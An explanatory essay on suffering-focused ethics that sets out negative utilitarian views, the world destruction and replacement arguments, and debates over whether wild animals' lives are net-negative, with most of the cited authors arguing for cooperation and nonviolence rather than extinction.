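# Why suffering-focused ethicists argue for cooperation and against extinction

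## What is suffering-focused ethics, and why does it raise the question of extinction?

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give priority to preventing suffering, especially severe suffering. Almost every moral outlook treats suffering as bad, but proponents of these views also think that relieving misery should usually take priority over making happy people happier or bringing more happy people into the world. Knutsson and Vinding, who defend such views, add that this priority comes in degrees, so no sharp line divides suffering-focused views from the rest of ethics. The concern is old. The Buddhist philosopher Shantideva urged in the eighth century that we should "dispel the pains of all", and Epicurus thought the goal of living was freedom from bodily pain and mental agitation.

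Critics often argue that anyone who takes the priority of reducing suffering seriously ought to welcome the end of humanity, or of all animal life. Most of the researchers and organisations who hold suffering-focused views disagree. Whether they can do so consistently depends a good deal on which view they hold, and these views differ widely.

People prioritise reducing suffering for different reasons. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) asks the reader to imagine two planets, one empty and one home to 1,000 miserable beings. A traveller with time for only one trip can either create a million happy beings on the empty planet or give the thousand the means to live happily. Many people would help the thousand. Yet hardly anyone is comfortable with creating new miserable beings, so there seems to be a strong reason against creating unhappy lives and a much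 weaker reason, or none, to create happy ones. Philosophers call these two judgements the Asymmetry.

Another argument for suffering-focused ethics starts from extreme suffering. Suppose you must choose between dying painlessly now and enduring the worst possible torture for a week, followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect virtual reality. Some people would choose to die. To those who would accept the torture, the Center on Long-Term Risk replies that accepting this trade for yourself doesn't justify imposing it on others, because when one being is tortured and another gets the bliss, nobody compensates the victim. The reply is fair, but it doesn't settle how much bliss, if any, would outweigh the suffering. The Center grants that the same person would beg to cancel the trade during the torture and might endorse it years later, which leaves no neutral moment from which to judge it.

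### The main kinds of view

The simplest suffering-focused view is strict negative utilitarianism, which holds that the only moral aim is to minimise total suffering. In the version that Knutsson and Vinding examine, an act is right if and only if no other available act would lead to a smaller sum of negative well-being. If H is the total happiness in an outcome and S is the total suffering, a classical utilitarian ranks outcomes by H − S, and a strict negative utilitarian ranks them by −S.

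*Three types of negative utilitarianism* (Tomasik, 2013) describes two forms besides this pure one. In negative-leaning utilitarianism, happiness counts but suffering counts for more, so the ranking is roughly H − kS, with k greater than 1. In lexical-threshold negative utilitarianism, suffering beyond a certain intensity outranks any amount of good. Outcomes are compared first by how much of this extreme suffering they contain, and happiness and milder pains matter only when there is a tie.

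Knutsson and Vinding quote an example from the philosopher Thomas Hurka that shows how these views differ. One can create either a world in which billions of people are ecstatically happy and one person has a brief toothache, or nothing. The strict negative utilitarian must choose nothing, since a toothache is more suffering than none. Hurka calls this absurd. The negative-leaning and threshold views clearly favour the happy world. If the one person is instead in unbearable agony, the strict and threshold views both favour nothing, while the negative-leaning view still favours the happy world unless k is enormous. Knutsson and Vinding reply that rival theories have worse implications in such choices, and that nobody can create such worlds in practice. Both replies have some force, though the second affects only how much the example matters and doesn't change what the views imply about it.

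Tomasik says he does not know which of the three he holds, and that it hardly matters because all of them lead to roughly the same practical conclusions. That may be true for most everyday decisions about reducing suffering, but it is less obvious for extinction, where much depends on whether a mostly happy world with some misery in it is better or worse than no world at all.

Many suffering-focused views are not utilitarian in any of these senses. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes most of them as pluralistic, meaning that they treat other things besides reducing suffering as morally important. This description doesn't indicate how many people hold each view. *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, a critical essay, partly supports it. The essay says that few people believe the strict version, and it directs its main objection at threshold views, which it says are more popular.

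Some pluralists add duties that limit what one may do to reduce suffering. In *Short Review on Part I*, an online discussion of his book, Vinding points to the academics Clark Wolf and Jamie Mayerfeld, who defend a duty to reduce suffering alongside duties not to kill and to respect people's autonomy. These duties are prima facie, meaning that each counts in every case but a weightier one can override it. Other authors prefer absolute prohibitions. Ohlsson, in a 1979 dissertation that Knutsson and Vinding summarise, held that one may never benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if this means someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. This norm rules out killing for the sake of people who are already doing well, but it does not plainly cover killing some to spare others from agony, which is the case critics have in mind.

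Animal Ethics' *Suffering-focused ethics* also describes character-based views, which center on compassion and care for those who suffer, and rule-based views, which forbid causing suffering or require people to relieve it.

### How extinction comes up

The reasoning that leads from a concern with suffering to an empty world is short:

1. A being that does not exist does not suffer.
2. The suffering in the world is vast, and wild animals, most of which die young, may bear most of it.
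3. Nothing good in the world can make up for suffering of that kind.
4. So a world without sentient beings would be better than this one.

Nobody disputes that the non-existent do not suffer, but people disagree about whether anything of value would be lost if no one existed. Knutsson and Vinding ask the reader to picture empty space. They see nothing missing or wasted there, and they think adding things could not make it better. They call this idea controversial and say that a suffering-focused view can do without it. According to a summary of his work in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Publications*, the essayist Teo Ajantaival holds that if only experiences count and none has positive value, any perfectly peaceful world is ideal, including an empty one.

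The claim about wild animals is empirical. Wild animal suffering means the harm that free-living animals undergo, whether from disease, hunger, cold and accidents or from human beings. It looks enormous because the vast majority of animals live in the wild and most animals have very many offspring, sometimes thousands or millions. Most of these offspring die, often shortly after birth and in ways that can be very painful. Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* (2023) gives the example of the Atlantic cod, of which only about one hatchling in a million reaches adulthood. The philosopher Oscar Horta has speculated that the average cod may therefore have a net-negative life, meaning one with more bad than good for the animal. This depends, among other things, on whether a newly hatched cod can feel anything, and Wild Animal Initiative describes "tremendous uncertainty" about which animals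 have net-negative lives.

Suffering-focused views disagree about whether anything can make up for suffering. Strict negative utilitarians hold that nothing can make up for any suffering, while those who believe in a lexical threshold hold this only for extreme suffering. On a negative-leaning view, whether an empty world would be better than this one depends on the totals of happiness and suffering. The same is true for classical utilitarians, who would also have to rank an empty world above this one if the suffering here outweighed the happiness. Not all suffering-focused views therefore imply that an empty world would be better, and other views can imply it too.

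An s-risk is a risk of future suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond any that has existed so far. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) considers such risks alongside the better-known risk of human extinction. DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* explains that they can arise as a side effect of some large project, through deliberate cruelty, or through natural processes that nobody stops. One of his examples is a civilisation that spreads wildlife through space with no thought for the animals. His nearest historical parallel is factory farming, which grew although nobody set out to make animals miserable. From 1970 onwards, people killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat, and by 2020 they were killing about 70 billion a year.

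If a spacefaring civilisation could multiply suffering in this way, ending civilisation early can look like a way to prevent it. Human extinction, though, would leave Earth's wild animals in place and remove the only species that might one day help them. Someone who follows the four steps to their conclusion therefore has to want the end of all sentient life, which is a much more demanding goal. Most work on s-risks has the more modest aim of making the worst futures less likely while civilisation goes on.

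### The organisations

Four bodies come up repeatedly in this debate, and they differ in how far they are committed to suffering-focused ethics at all.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is a British research charity. It began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute and took its present name in March 2020, according to its EA Forum entry. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. On its *About us* page, the charity describes its primary ethical focus as reducing involuntary suffering, within a framework of "commonsensical value pluralism" and with a strong emphasis on cooperation. It currently researches worst-case risks from advanced AI.

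The Center for Reducing Suffering is a think tank that Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded in 2020. According to its *About us* page, it is concerned with all sentient beings, including wild animals and invertebrates, and its main priority is reducing s-risks. It argues for cooperation partly on the ground that almost everyone, whatever their other values, would like to avoid the worst futures.

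Animal Ethics promotes respect for non-human animals through outreach, research and education, according to its *About us* page. It supports measures such as vaccinating wild animals and helping them in natural disasters. The organisation publishes introductions to suffering-focused ethics, but people with quite different moral theories could share its stated vision of a world in which all sentient beings receive moral consideration.

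Wild Animal Initiative is a scientific organisation, not a suffering-focused one in the philosophical sense. Its *Mission & Values* describes its mission as accelerating science that helps wild animals, and lists questions such as what conditions allow animals to live happily. That question would have little point for someone who thought happiness worthless. The organisation funds and carries out research on wild animal welfare, which aims to understand and improve the lives of individual free-living animals rather than conserve species. It tends to favour projects on natural threats such as starvation and disease because these receive little attention for how common they are.

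Many people in this field reject negative utilitarianism outright. In *Why Research into Wild Animal Suffering Concerns me*, an online discussion, a writer suspects that decades of research will end with a recommendation to purge the world of animals. A co-founder of Wild Animal Initiative replies that almost none of the people who work professionally in the field are full negative utilitarians, though many, including the co-founder, are very focused on suffering. The co-founder also recalls that participants in a 2018 summit on wild animal welfare agreed unanimously that the perspective was unproductive. Another former worker in the field says much the same about close colleagues. These are informal impressions from insiders with an interest in reassuring the public, and they can't replace a survey, but they are consistent with what Wild Animal Initiative publishes.

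Still, the suspicion has some basis. In *Core Concepts*, Wild Animal Initiative lists as open questions whether people should reduce a population whose members' lives are inevitably net-negative, and what the most humane way to do so would be. Reducing a population stops short of eliminating it. The co-founder says no acquaintance thinks animals would be better off dead, and contrasts that view with the idea that lower fertility would spare many young animals a very short and bad life while the survivors fare better. Wildlife managers already use fertility control on horses and cats.

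### Judging, wanting and acting

Much of the disagreement over extinction comes from failing to distinguish between judging that a world without suffering beings would be better, wanting extinction, and acting to bring it about.

Knutsson and Vinding point out that judging one outcome better than another does not by itself settle what anyone should do. One can consistently hold that nothing has positive value and that it is wrong to destroy anything. Someone who sees no positive value in the world also need not rank its destruction as the best outcome, because being destroyed may be bad for those who are destroyed, or the act of destroying may be bad in itself. The best outcome might then be one in which suffering ends peacefully and voluntarily.

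Someone who finds nothing to regret in a universe that never contained life may still not want life in this one to end, because living beings want to go on living and have projects that death would cut short. But efilism, an online movement whose name comes from "life" spelled backwards, holds that sentient life should end.

The kind of suffering-focused view someone holds matters most when the question is whether to act. A pluralist who accepts a duty not to kill has a reason to refuse, even if the empty world would be better and the button were within reach. A strict negative utilitarian has no such duty. By the definition above, the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering, so killing everyone painlessly would be right if it really did that. This is the core of the world destruction argument. Vinding insists that support for violence does not follow from a suffering-focused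 view, and for pluralists his claim is well founded. Strict negative utilitarians must base their restraint on the likely consequences of trying or on doubts about their own theory. Ajantaival thinks that even consequentialists who see no positive value in anything have strong practical reasons for non-violence and for cooperation with people whose values differ from theirs.

Suffering-focused writers give several reasons not to seek extinction. They point to uncertainty about morality and about the facts, and to the gains from compromise. They also argue that seeking extinction damages the cause of reducing suffering, and that giving an AI this aim would be dangerous. Finally, there may be a reason to cooperate even with distant agents whom one can never meet.

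## Does a suffering-focused view imply that the world should be destroyed?

The world destruction argument is the best-known objection to negative utilitarianism, and its English version began as a reply to Karl Popper. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper wrote that people who suffer have a claim on our help, while people who are already doing well have no similar claim to more happiness. He wanted societies to aim for the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness for the greatest number. In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart replied to Popper, named the principle "negative utilitarianism" and described a ruler who could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly. If the only moral aim is to minimise suffering, the ruler has a duty to do it.

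Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. An act is right if and only if no other available act would lead to less total suffering.
2. The ruler can kill everyone without causing any suffering.
3. If people go on living, they will suffer at least a little.
4. So killing everyone would lead to less suffering than letting people live, and the ruler ought to do it.
5. Killing everyone would be wrong.
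6. So the principle in step 1 is false.

Even if human life were wonderful on the whole, one future headache would be enough to make step 3 true. The argument does require, however, that the ruler has no better option and that nobody outside humanity suffers more as a result.

Popper did not hold the principle that Smart attacked. Ord reports in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* that Popper supposed Smart's conclusion would follow if the principle were a criterion of right action, but said he had meant it only as a rule of thumb for public policy. Magnus Vinding disputes this reading in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, arguing that Popper saw fighting suffering as a general duty. Ord and Vinding agree, though, that Popper was not a utilitarian.

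Strict negative utilitarians can't reject step 1. They have to accept that the ruler should kill everyone, argue that nobody will ever be in the ruler's position, or show that the theories their critics prefer have problems at least as serious.

### The replacement argument

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, takes the last of these routes. Many of the philosophers who use Smart's argument are sympathetic to classical utilitarianism, which Knutsson calls traditional, and he points out that this theory can also require killing everyone. He takes the idea from the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who described the replacement argument in 1984. According to this argument, a traditional utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy people replace them. In the case that Knutsson calls Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill all sentient beings and replace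 them with genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines whose lives will contain slightly more well-being in total. In Suboptimal Paradise, the victims live in a world without suffering, and traditional utilitarianism still implies that killing them is right if their replacements would be a little happier.

Suppose the world will contain 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering from now on. Someone can leave it alone, painlessly kill everyone, or painlessly replace everyone with beings who will have 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering.

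| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Traditional utilitarianism (H − S) | Strict negative utilitarianism (−S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alive | 100 | 40 | 60 | −40 |
| Annihilate everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace everyone | 100 | 10 | 90 | −10 |

In this example, the traditional utilitarian would replace everyone and the strict negative utilitarian would annihilate everyone. Negative-leaning utilitarians, who rank outcomes by happiness minus k times suffering (H − kS), prefer replacement to leaving the existing people alive whatever the value of k, and they prefer annihilation to both once k exceeds 10.

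The replacements don't have to suffer less than we do. If they would have 200 units of happiness and 60 of suffering, their total is 140, so killing us is right under traditional utilitarianism. A strict negative utilitarian who could choose only between this replacement and the existing world would keep the existing world, because it has only 40 units of suffering. Knutsson uses such cases to answer the defence that traditional utilitarianism recommends killing everyone only in some of the situations where it is possible. The same is true of negative utilitarianism, and in some situations only traditional utilitarianism recommends killing everyone.

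Traditional utilitarianism can also imply that everyone should be annihilated without replacement. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, R. N. Smart's brother, thought that a classical utilitarian could be a "benevolent world exploder" only by sharing Schopenhauer's pessimistic belief that sentient beings are mostly more miserable than happy. Knutsson replies that much less is needed, because the sum of future well-being is what counts, and that sum could be negative even if everyone alive today is happy.

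Knutsson's reply defends negative utilitarianism only by comparison with classical utilitarianism. If both theories imply that mass murder could be right, one may reasonably conclude that both are false, and a critic who believes that people have a right to life can raise the objection against both. The reply does work well against utilitarian critics, however. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, even Gustafsson, who wrote *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, grants that many common objections to the theory have counterparts against classical utilitarianism.

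### Objections to Knutsson's comparison

A traditional utilitarian might say that their theory recommends killing everyone in far fewer possible situations than a suffering-focused theory does. Knutsson answers that nobody has explained how to count possible situations, so "fewer" has no clear meaning.

The objection is more promising if it concerns what people value. Traditional utilitarians who replace a population still count the good in the lives they end, whereas strict negative utilitarians give no positive weight to any part of anyone's life, however much the person living it treasures it. A traditional utilitarian would end a paradise with a million units of happiness and one unit of suffering only for something even better, but a strict negative utilitarian would end it to prevent the one unit of suffering. Most people would regard that as a terrible loss.

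One of Knutsson's answers to this kind of worry is that sentient beings now fare so badly that ending their lives would not be much of a loss. He cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. The economist F. Bailey Norwood rated the lives of chickens raised for meat at 3 and those of caged laying hens at −8, while the animal welfare specialist Sara Shields rated them at −8 and −7. Knutsson calls these judgement calls, and the disagreement over chickens raised for meat shows how rough they are. This answer doesn't apply to the imaginary paradise, where life is good by stipulation. It also doesn't distinguish between the two theories, since both favour an empty world if suffering outweighs happiness.

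In the version of the paper he put online, Knutsson (2017) also argues that killing to prevent something bad is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. For example, people euthanise injured animals, and police officers shoot someone who is about to commit murder. Killing people to create happier ones seems much harder to excuse. This argument has some force, but the police officer shoots an aggressor and the animal is killed to end its own suffering, whereas the ruler would kill billions of people who have done nothing wrong and who mostly want to live.

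His most radical answer is that positive well-being doesn't exist. When he examines his own experiences, including major accomplishments, he finds mainly relief and nothing he would rate above neutral. If he is right, the paradise contains no positive well-being for the strict view to ignore. He recognises that others describe their experiences differently, and thinks the disagreement may come down to basic judgements that he is unsure how to argue any further. Anyone confident that some of their experiences are good will find this unpersuasive.

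He adds that a negative utilitarian has practical reasons to respect what others value, since cooperation helps reduce suffering. This may bring the theory's advice closer to what most people want, but it doesn't change the theory's values.

The replacement argument therefore answers only part of the objection. Knutsson distinguishes the charge that negative utilitarians would be willing to kill everyone from the charge that they give suffering too much weight. A critic can accept the replacement argument as a good answer to the first charge and still press the second.

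Another possible defence is that good utilitarians wouldn't make such calculations. Indirect utilitarians judge acts by their results but advise people to live by ordinary moral rules, because people who constantly calculate tend to do worse. Knutsson thinks this defence fails for both theories. The killing would still be right by each theory's own standard, even if a well-trained person would refuse to do it. And it might be best for a few people, such as presidents or dictators, to be prepared to calculate when the stakes are enormous.

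### The hypothetical question and the practical one

Ajantaival (2022) sees no independent positive value in anything and calls such views minimalist. He approaches the ruler's choice differently, by separating two questions that critics often confuse. The hypothetical question is whether it would be better for some imperfect world to end instantly than to continue. The practical question is whether anyone should try to empty the real world. He considers only the hardest versions of minimalism, which count nothing but experiences and judge acts purely by their consequences.

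He answers yes to the hypothetical question. Even if a world contained any number of blissful lives and only one tiny problem, it would be better for that world to end. He argues that this sounds worse than it is because of two biases. Status quo bias is an irrational preference for the way things already are. Someone might oppose giving patients access to pain relief, yet be unwilling to take it away if they already had it. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm that we allow more leniently than equal harm that we cause. Many people would think it worse to infect a healthy island population with a disease than to leave a sick one untreated, even if withholding treatment saved them nothing and the results were the same.

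To correct for both biases, Ajantaival reverses the choice. He asks whether you, as an outsider whom the result can't affect, would create a world exactly like the imperfect world's future if no world existed. He thinks that if you wouldn't, you have no good reason to object to the imperfect world's ending. A consequentialist must treat the two choices alike, since each is between the same world and nothing.

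The test helps him less than it seems to. Hurka's example of billions of ecstatic people and one toothache is already a choice about creating a world, and many people still think that creating nothing would be absurd, so status quo bias can't explain their reaction. The reversal also leaves out what non-consequentialists object to, which is killing existing people who have plans and a claim not to be killed. Nobody has a claim to be created, so treating the two choices differently need not be a bias.

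Ajantaival's objections to rival theories are stronger. Any view that lets happiness outweigh suffering implies that a large enough paradise that ends in hell for its inhabitants is better than an everlasting world of untroubled contentment. Classical utilitarianism also implies that adding a small population in constant agony can be an improvement if it makes an enormous happy population slightly happier. As with replacement, these cases show that minimalists aren't alone in facing repellent conclusions, though thoughtful people will differ on which conclusions are worst.

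In practice, he firmly denies that the view implies we should destroy the world. Real people can't end the world without pain, side effects or uncertainty, and real lives affect other lives. A minimalist may therefore have strong reasons to protect a life that contains more bad than good, because it helps others and norms against killing prevent a great deal of suffering.

### Which views escape the argument

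A suffering-focused view escapes Smart's argument if it rejects the principle that only the amount of suffering matters to right action. But adding other values isn't always enough. Knutsson describes a pluralist who cares about well-being, beauty and courage. This person's theory might still recommend bravely replacing everyone with happier beings in a more beautiful world. To avoid this, a pluralist theory needs something that specifically counts against killing.

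There are two ways to add this, and they protect against different things. One is to count killing as part of what makes an outcome bad. Ajantaival mentions views on which premature death, frustrated preferences or violations of rights are bad even if nobody feels them. These views make annihilation worse than it first appears, but the harm can still be outweighed. Killing everyone now would frustrate billions of people's wish to live, but if humanity survives for a million years, far more people will have far more wishes frustrated. A view that only minimises total harm could therefore still favour annihilation.

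The other way is to limit what people may do, whatever the outcome. An absolute prohibition on killing innocent people rules out the ruler's act. On the pluralist views that Wolf and Mayerfeld defend, the duty not to kill is only prima facie, so it rules out the act only if it is strong enough to outweigh the vast future suffering in these thought experiments.

Negative-leaning views may or may not imply that the world should be destroyed. With 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, a view that counts suffering k times as much as happiness favours leaving people alive over annihilation as long as k is below 2.5. On a threshold view, the answer depends on whether any of the 40 units is extreme suffering. If some of it is, the world's happiness can't outweigh it, and the view favours annihilation unless something else constrains the choice.

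### Ord's criticism

Toby Ord, a philosopher sympathetic to utilitarianism, objects to giving suffering more weight than happiness at all, and his case doesn't rest on world destruction. He asks the reader to imagine a joyful utopia that is about to lose almost all its happiness, leaving its inhabitants with bland food and background music but no suffering. A strict negative utilitarian who could prevent this would have no reason to do so. If happiness counts only as a tie-breaker, the theory gives a reason to help, but it would still require destroying the utopia's joys to spare one inhabitant a prick from a rose thorn.

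The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that Ord describes happiness as something people lose, which invites readers to picture disappointed people, although nobody in the example would mind. If one starts from nothing and chooses which of the two worlds to create, the Center thinks there may be nothing wrong with choosing the untroubled one. Ajantaival uses the same reversal, and it has the same limits. It removes a misleading picture, but many people would still create the joyful world.

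Ord challenges threshold views with an argument about continuity. Arrange pains in a long sequence from agony to a pinprick so that each is barely less intense than the one before. If each pain is only finitely many times worse than the next, agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick, because the product of finitely many finite numbers is finite. Some amount of happiness can outweigh a pinprick, so a large enough amount should outweigh agony. To avoid this conclusion, Ord says, defenders of a threshold must accept a sudden jump either between two almost identical pains, when one more person gets a pinprick, or in how much value happiness can add.

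Knutsson (2016) replies that a threshold need not be sharp. Some people are bald and others aren't, yet no single hair makes the difference. He also suggests that the value of happiness could level off. If no amount of happiness could be worth more than a million units, say, it could outweigh suffering that counts for 500,000 but never suffering that counts for two million. These replies show that threshold views can be consistent, but anyone who accepts a ceiling must also accept that, beyond some point, making billions more people happy adds almost no value.

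Ord's most troubling argument is that negative utilitarianism can make things worse for everyone. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in exchange for 10 units of happiness, and the exchange would improve each of their lives. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the result is 10 − 15 = −5, so the exchange is wrong under the theory even though it benefits everyone. Ord thinks people make such exchanges constantly, for example when they go to the gym or run for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Knutsson answers that these examples aren't clearly exchanges of suffering for happiness, since exercise prevents illness and poor sleep, and running for a bus may not involve suffering at all. This reply works for the gym but not for the exchange of 5 for 10, which Ord defines as an exchange of suffering for happiness. Defenders of negative utilitarianism have to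 say that the 10 units aren't good for the people who want them, or that an exchange can be wrong even if it is good for everyone.

Ord also applies the objection to individual killings. He argues that if most human lives contain more bad than good, negative utilitarians should think it good, other things being equal, when people are murdered. He doubts that grief and other side effects could outweigh the supposed benefit. Whether negative utilitarians have reason to oppose killing in practice therefore depends heavily on how large those effects are.

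### Would an attempt reduce suffering?

Smart's ruler succeeds by definition. A real person would have to consider failure. Suppose suffering will be S if nobody interferes, R if the attempt succeeds and F if it fails, with failure the worst of the three. If p is the chance of success, the attempt reduces expected suffering only if

p > (F − S) / (F − R).

If S is 40, as in the earlier example, and success would leave 10 units of suffering while failure would leave 60, the attempt needs a better than 40 per cent chance of success. If failure would instead lead to a far more brutal world with 1,000 units, it needs about 97 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much the required chance depends on how bad failure would be and how much suffering would remain after success.

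An attempt to destroy the world would very likely fail. Knutsson notes that a nuclear war would seemingly not cause human extinction, and that other routes would be extremely difficult. A partial catastrophe would leave survivors injured, hungry and bereaved, with weaker institutions to help them. It could also make later societies more violent and less willing to care about suffering, so the value of F might be very high.

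Even human extinction might not reduce suffering, because the surviving wild animals would have more room to multiply and nobody to help them. If R is larger than S for this reason, no chance of success is high enough. Extending the plan to all animals would make success much less likely, and sentient life could evolve again. Knutsson adds that a new civilisation might eventually arise on Earth and spread through space, and nobody knows whether it would cause more suffering than ours.

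Knutsson also lists reasons to think extinction could reduce suffering. It would prevent humanity from multiplying suffering by settling other planets, and a successor civilisation might not have time to evolve before Earth becomes uninhabitable. So we can't be certain that human extinction would increase suffering. The stronger argument against trying to cause it is that even a successful attempt could either increase or reduce suffering, while the damage from trying is much more predictable.

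A negative utilitarian must also compare an attempt to destroy the world with every alternative, not just with doing nothing. Ajantaival argues that minimalists can do more by working with others to prevent the worst futures. For a strict negative utilitarian, a decent future is much closer in value to no future than to one that goes terribly wrong. Ajantaival also recommends treating nonviolence as a practically absolute rule, partly because eroding it would make those terrible futures more likely.

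He suspects that the idea of ending all suffering on Earth appeals to people partly because it sounds complete. In one experiment he cites, participants preferred saving 225 lives out of 300 to saving 230 out of 920, although on reflection most agreed that they should save the larger number. Similarly, emptying one planet may seem more satisfying than reducing a risk of suffering on billions of planets, even if reducing the risk would prevent far more suffering.

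Ajantaival also considers a civilisation that is able and motivated to prevent all life on Earth, painlessly and permanently. He argues that such a civilisation could probably do more good by surviving and preventing extreme suffering elsewhere in the reachable universe. That is plausible if there is suffering elsewhere that it could reach, and if its concern for others would last. Otherwise, a strict negative utilitarian would have much less reason to want it to survive.

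## Are most wild animals' lives bad, and what follows if nobody knows?

If happiness can make up for suffering, whether an empty planet would be better than this one depends largely on how good or bad wild animals' lives are, because wild animals vastly outnumber farmed animals and people. Tomasik (2015, *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*) argues that suffering plausibly outweighs happiness in nature, partly because so many animals die young.

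In a population whose size stays roughly constant, each mother leaves on average only one daughter that grows up to breed. In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng reports that a female American lobster lays about 8,500 eggs in one spawning, a bullfrog 6,000 to 20,000 and a common scallop about two million, so nearly every animal that begins life in these species dies before adulthood. Even adults often fail to breed, because in many species a few of the strongest males do most of the mating. Ng found it hard to believe that an animal that starves, is killed by a predator or never mates has positive welfare, meaning more enjoyment than suffering over its life.

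### Ng's argument from evolution

Ng also tried to prove that suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature. He assumed that pleasure and pain evolved as rewards and penalties. Eating feels good and starving feels bad because animals with those feelings left more offspring.

This doesn't explain why animals suffer at all, since great pleasure for success and mild pleasure for failure might motivate them just as well. Ng argues that feelings use up energy and tissue, and that each extra unit of feeling uses more than the one before. One unit of pleasure for success and one unit of pain for failure therefore use less energy and tissue than two units of pleasure for success.

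Now suppose that n animals fail to breed for every one that succeeds. The successful animal gets enjoyment E at a bodily cost of C_E, and each failing animal gets suffering S at a cost of C_S. Ng assumed that pleasure and pain are equally cheap to produce, so the same function f turns cost into feeling in both cases. Natural selection then favours the largest incentive, E + S, that a fixed total cost of C_E + nC_S can buy. The solution satisfies

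f′(C_S) = n f′(C_E),

where f′ is the extra feeling that one more unit of cost produces. Because returns diminish, f′ is larger when less has already gone into the feeling. So whenever n is greater than 1, C_S is smaller than C_E, and each failing animal suffers less than the successful one enjoys. Pain becomes expensive when most animals have to feel it. Ng called this a "God-made" fairness between species, and he had not expected to find it.

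He still concluded from a diagram that the failing animals' total suffering, nS, exceeds the successful animal's enjoyment, E, and he called this result the Buddhist Premise.

Zach Freitas-Groff, then a doctoral student in economics at Stanford, noticed that the last step doesn't follow. He and Ng published a correction together, which Freitas-Groff (2019), in *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?*, explains for a general audience. As n rises, more animals suffer but each suffers less, and diminishing returns alone don't determine which effect is larger. If f(C) = C^a, with a between 0 and 1, the ratio of total suffering to total enjoyment is

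nS / E = n^((1 − 2a)/(1 − a)).

This is greater than 1 when a is below one half and smaller than 1 when a is above it. With 100 failures for every success, the results differ enormously:

| a | Suffering of each failing animal, as a share of E | Total suffering, as a multiple of E |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | about 0.2 | about 22 |
| 1/2 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

All three functions have the diminishing returns that Ng assumed. Guaranteeing that suffering predominates requires the stronger assumption that the square of f also has diminishing returns, and nobody knows whether it does in any real animal.

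Freitas-Groff stresses that suffering may well predominate in nature despite the correction. He thinks both versions of the model are probably deeply flawed, partly because ecosystems keep changing and evolution has to build on whatever already exists. Wild Animal Initiative publicised the correction in *Correcting a model on the balance of suffering in nature* (2019). Freitas-Groff suspects that many writers relied on the original result without realising it, because they cited works that cited Ng. But a contributor to *Why Research into Wild Animal Suffering Concerns me* remembers that people who discussed the topic in 2016 treated the proof as one of several lines of evidence. Losing it would have made them somewhat less confident without changing their practical conclusions. That seems reasonable, since the observation that most young animals die doesn't depend on the proof.

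### Does evolution make early deaths less painful?

Some people took the correction as good news, because if natural selection makes pain milder where it is almost unavoidable, the huge number of early deaths might matter less than it seems. In *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, Gloor (2026) thinks this reasoning is plausible for a few animals but weak for most.

Adult mayflies live for a day or two, so pain that teaches them to protect their limbs would do them little good. Baby sea turtles are very likely to die young, but a survivor may need its limbs for 50 to 80 years. Every turtle that breeds has benefited from feeling pain, and Gloor sees no reason why turtles would have evolved to feel it only after the dangerous early period. So whether young animals evolve to feel pain depends more on how useful pain is to the survivors than on what proportion survive.

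Other kinds of suffering don't fit the trade-off. An animal that got used to hunger would stop looking for food, so hunger has to keep hurting however common it is. An animal with internal parasites may be in pain for a long time even though it can't remove them, and natural selection does little to prevent arthritis in animals that have already bred. Gloor adds that an animal in constant misery can often still reproduce, whereas one in constant bliss would probably stop doing what it needs to survive. He quotes Freitas-Groff as agreeing that such arguments deserve little weight. Gloor concludes that people should either remain uncertain or study the lives of particular animals closely.

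Evolutionary reasoning can also favour optimism. The philosophers Browning and Veit suggest that animals may have a "joy of living", a slightly pleasant baseline that keeps them active. Depressed people often lack motivation, and a wild animal that lost its motivation would starve. Gloor expects the reverse, because hunger, fear and discomfort signal that something needs correcting, and there are many more ways for things to be wrong than to be exactly right. Both accounts predict that an animal will keep searching for food, so it is very hard to tell from its behaviour whether the search feels good or merely relieves something bad.

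### Whole lives and short lives

Browning and Veit also think that pessimists pay too much attention to death. A predator usually kills in minutes, and a surge of adrenaline may numb the pain at first, as it often does in injured people. Before the attack, the animal may have spent years eating, resting, playing, exploring and enjoying company.

The philosopher Michael Plant quantifies this point in *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, replying to Tomasik. A zebra that lives for 25 years and takes six minutes to die spends less than a millionth of its life dying. If the rest of its life was pleasant overall, its death could outweigh that pleasure only if the average minute of dying was at least 2,190,000 times as bad as the average other minute was good. Plant finds that hard to believe.

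Tomasik answers on his website, Reducing Suffering, that wild zebras live for about nine years on average, which lowers the figure to about 790,000. He accepts that this makes little difference. He objects mainly to Plant's intuition about the trade. He finds it obvious that a minute in the lions' jaws matters more than millions of minutes of mild happiness, although he suspects most people would disagree.

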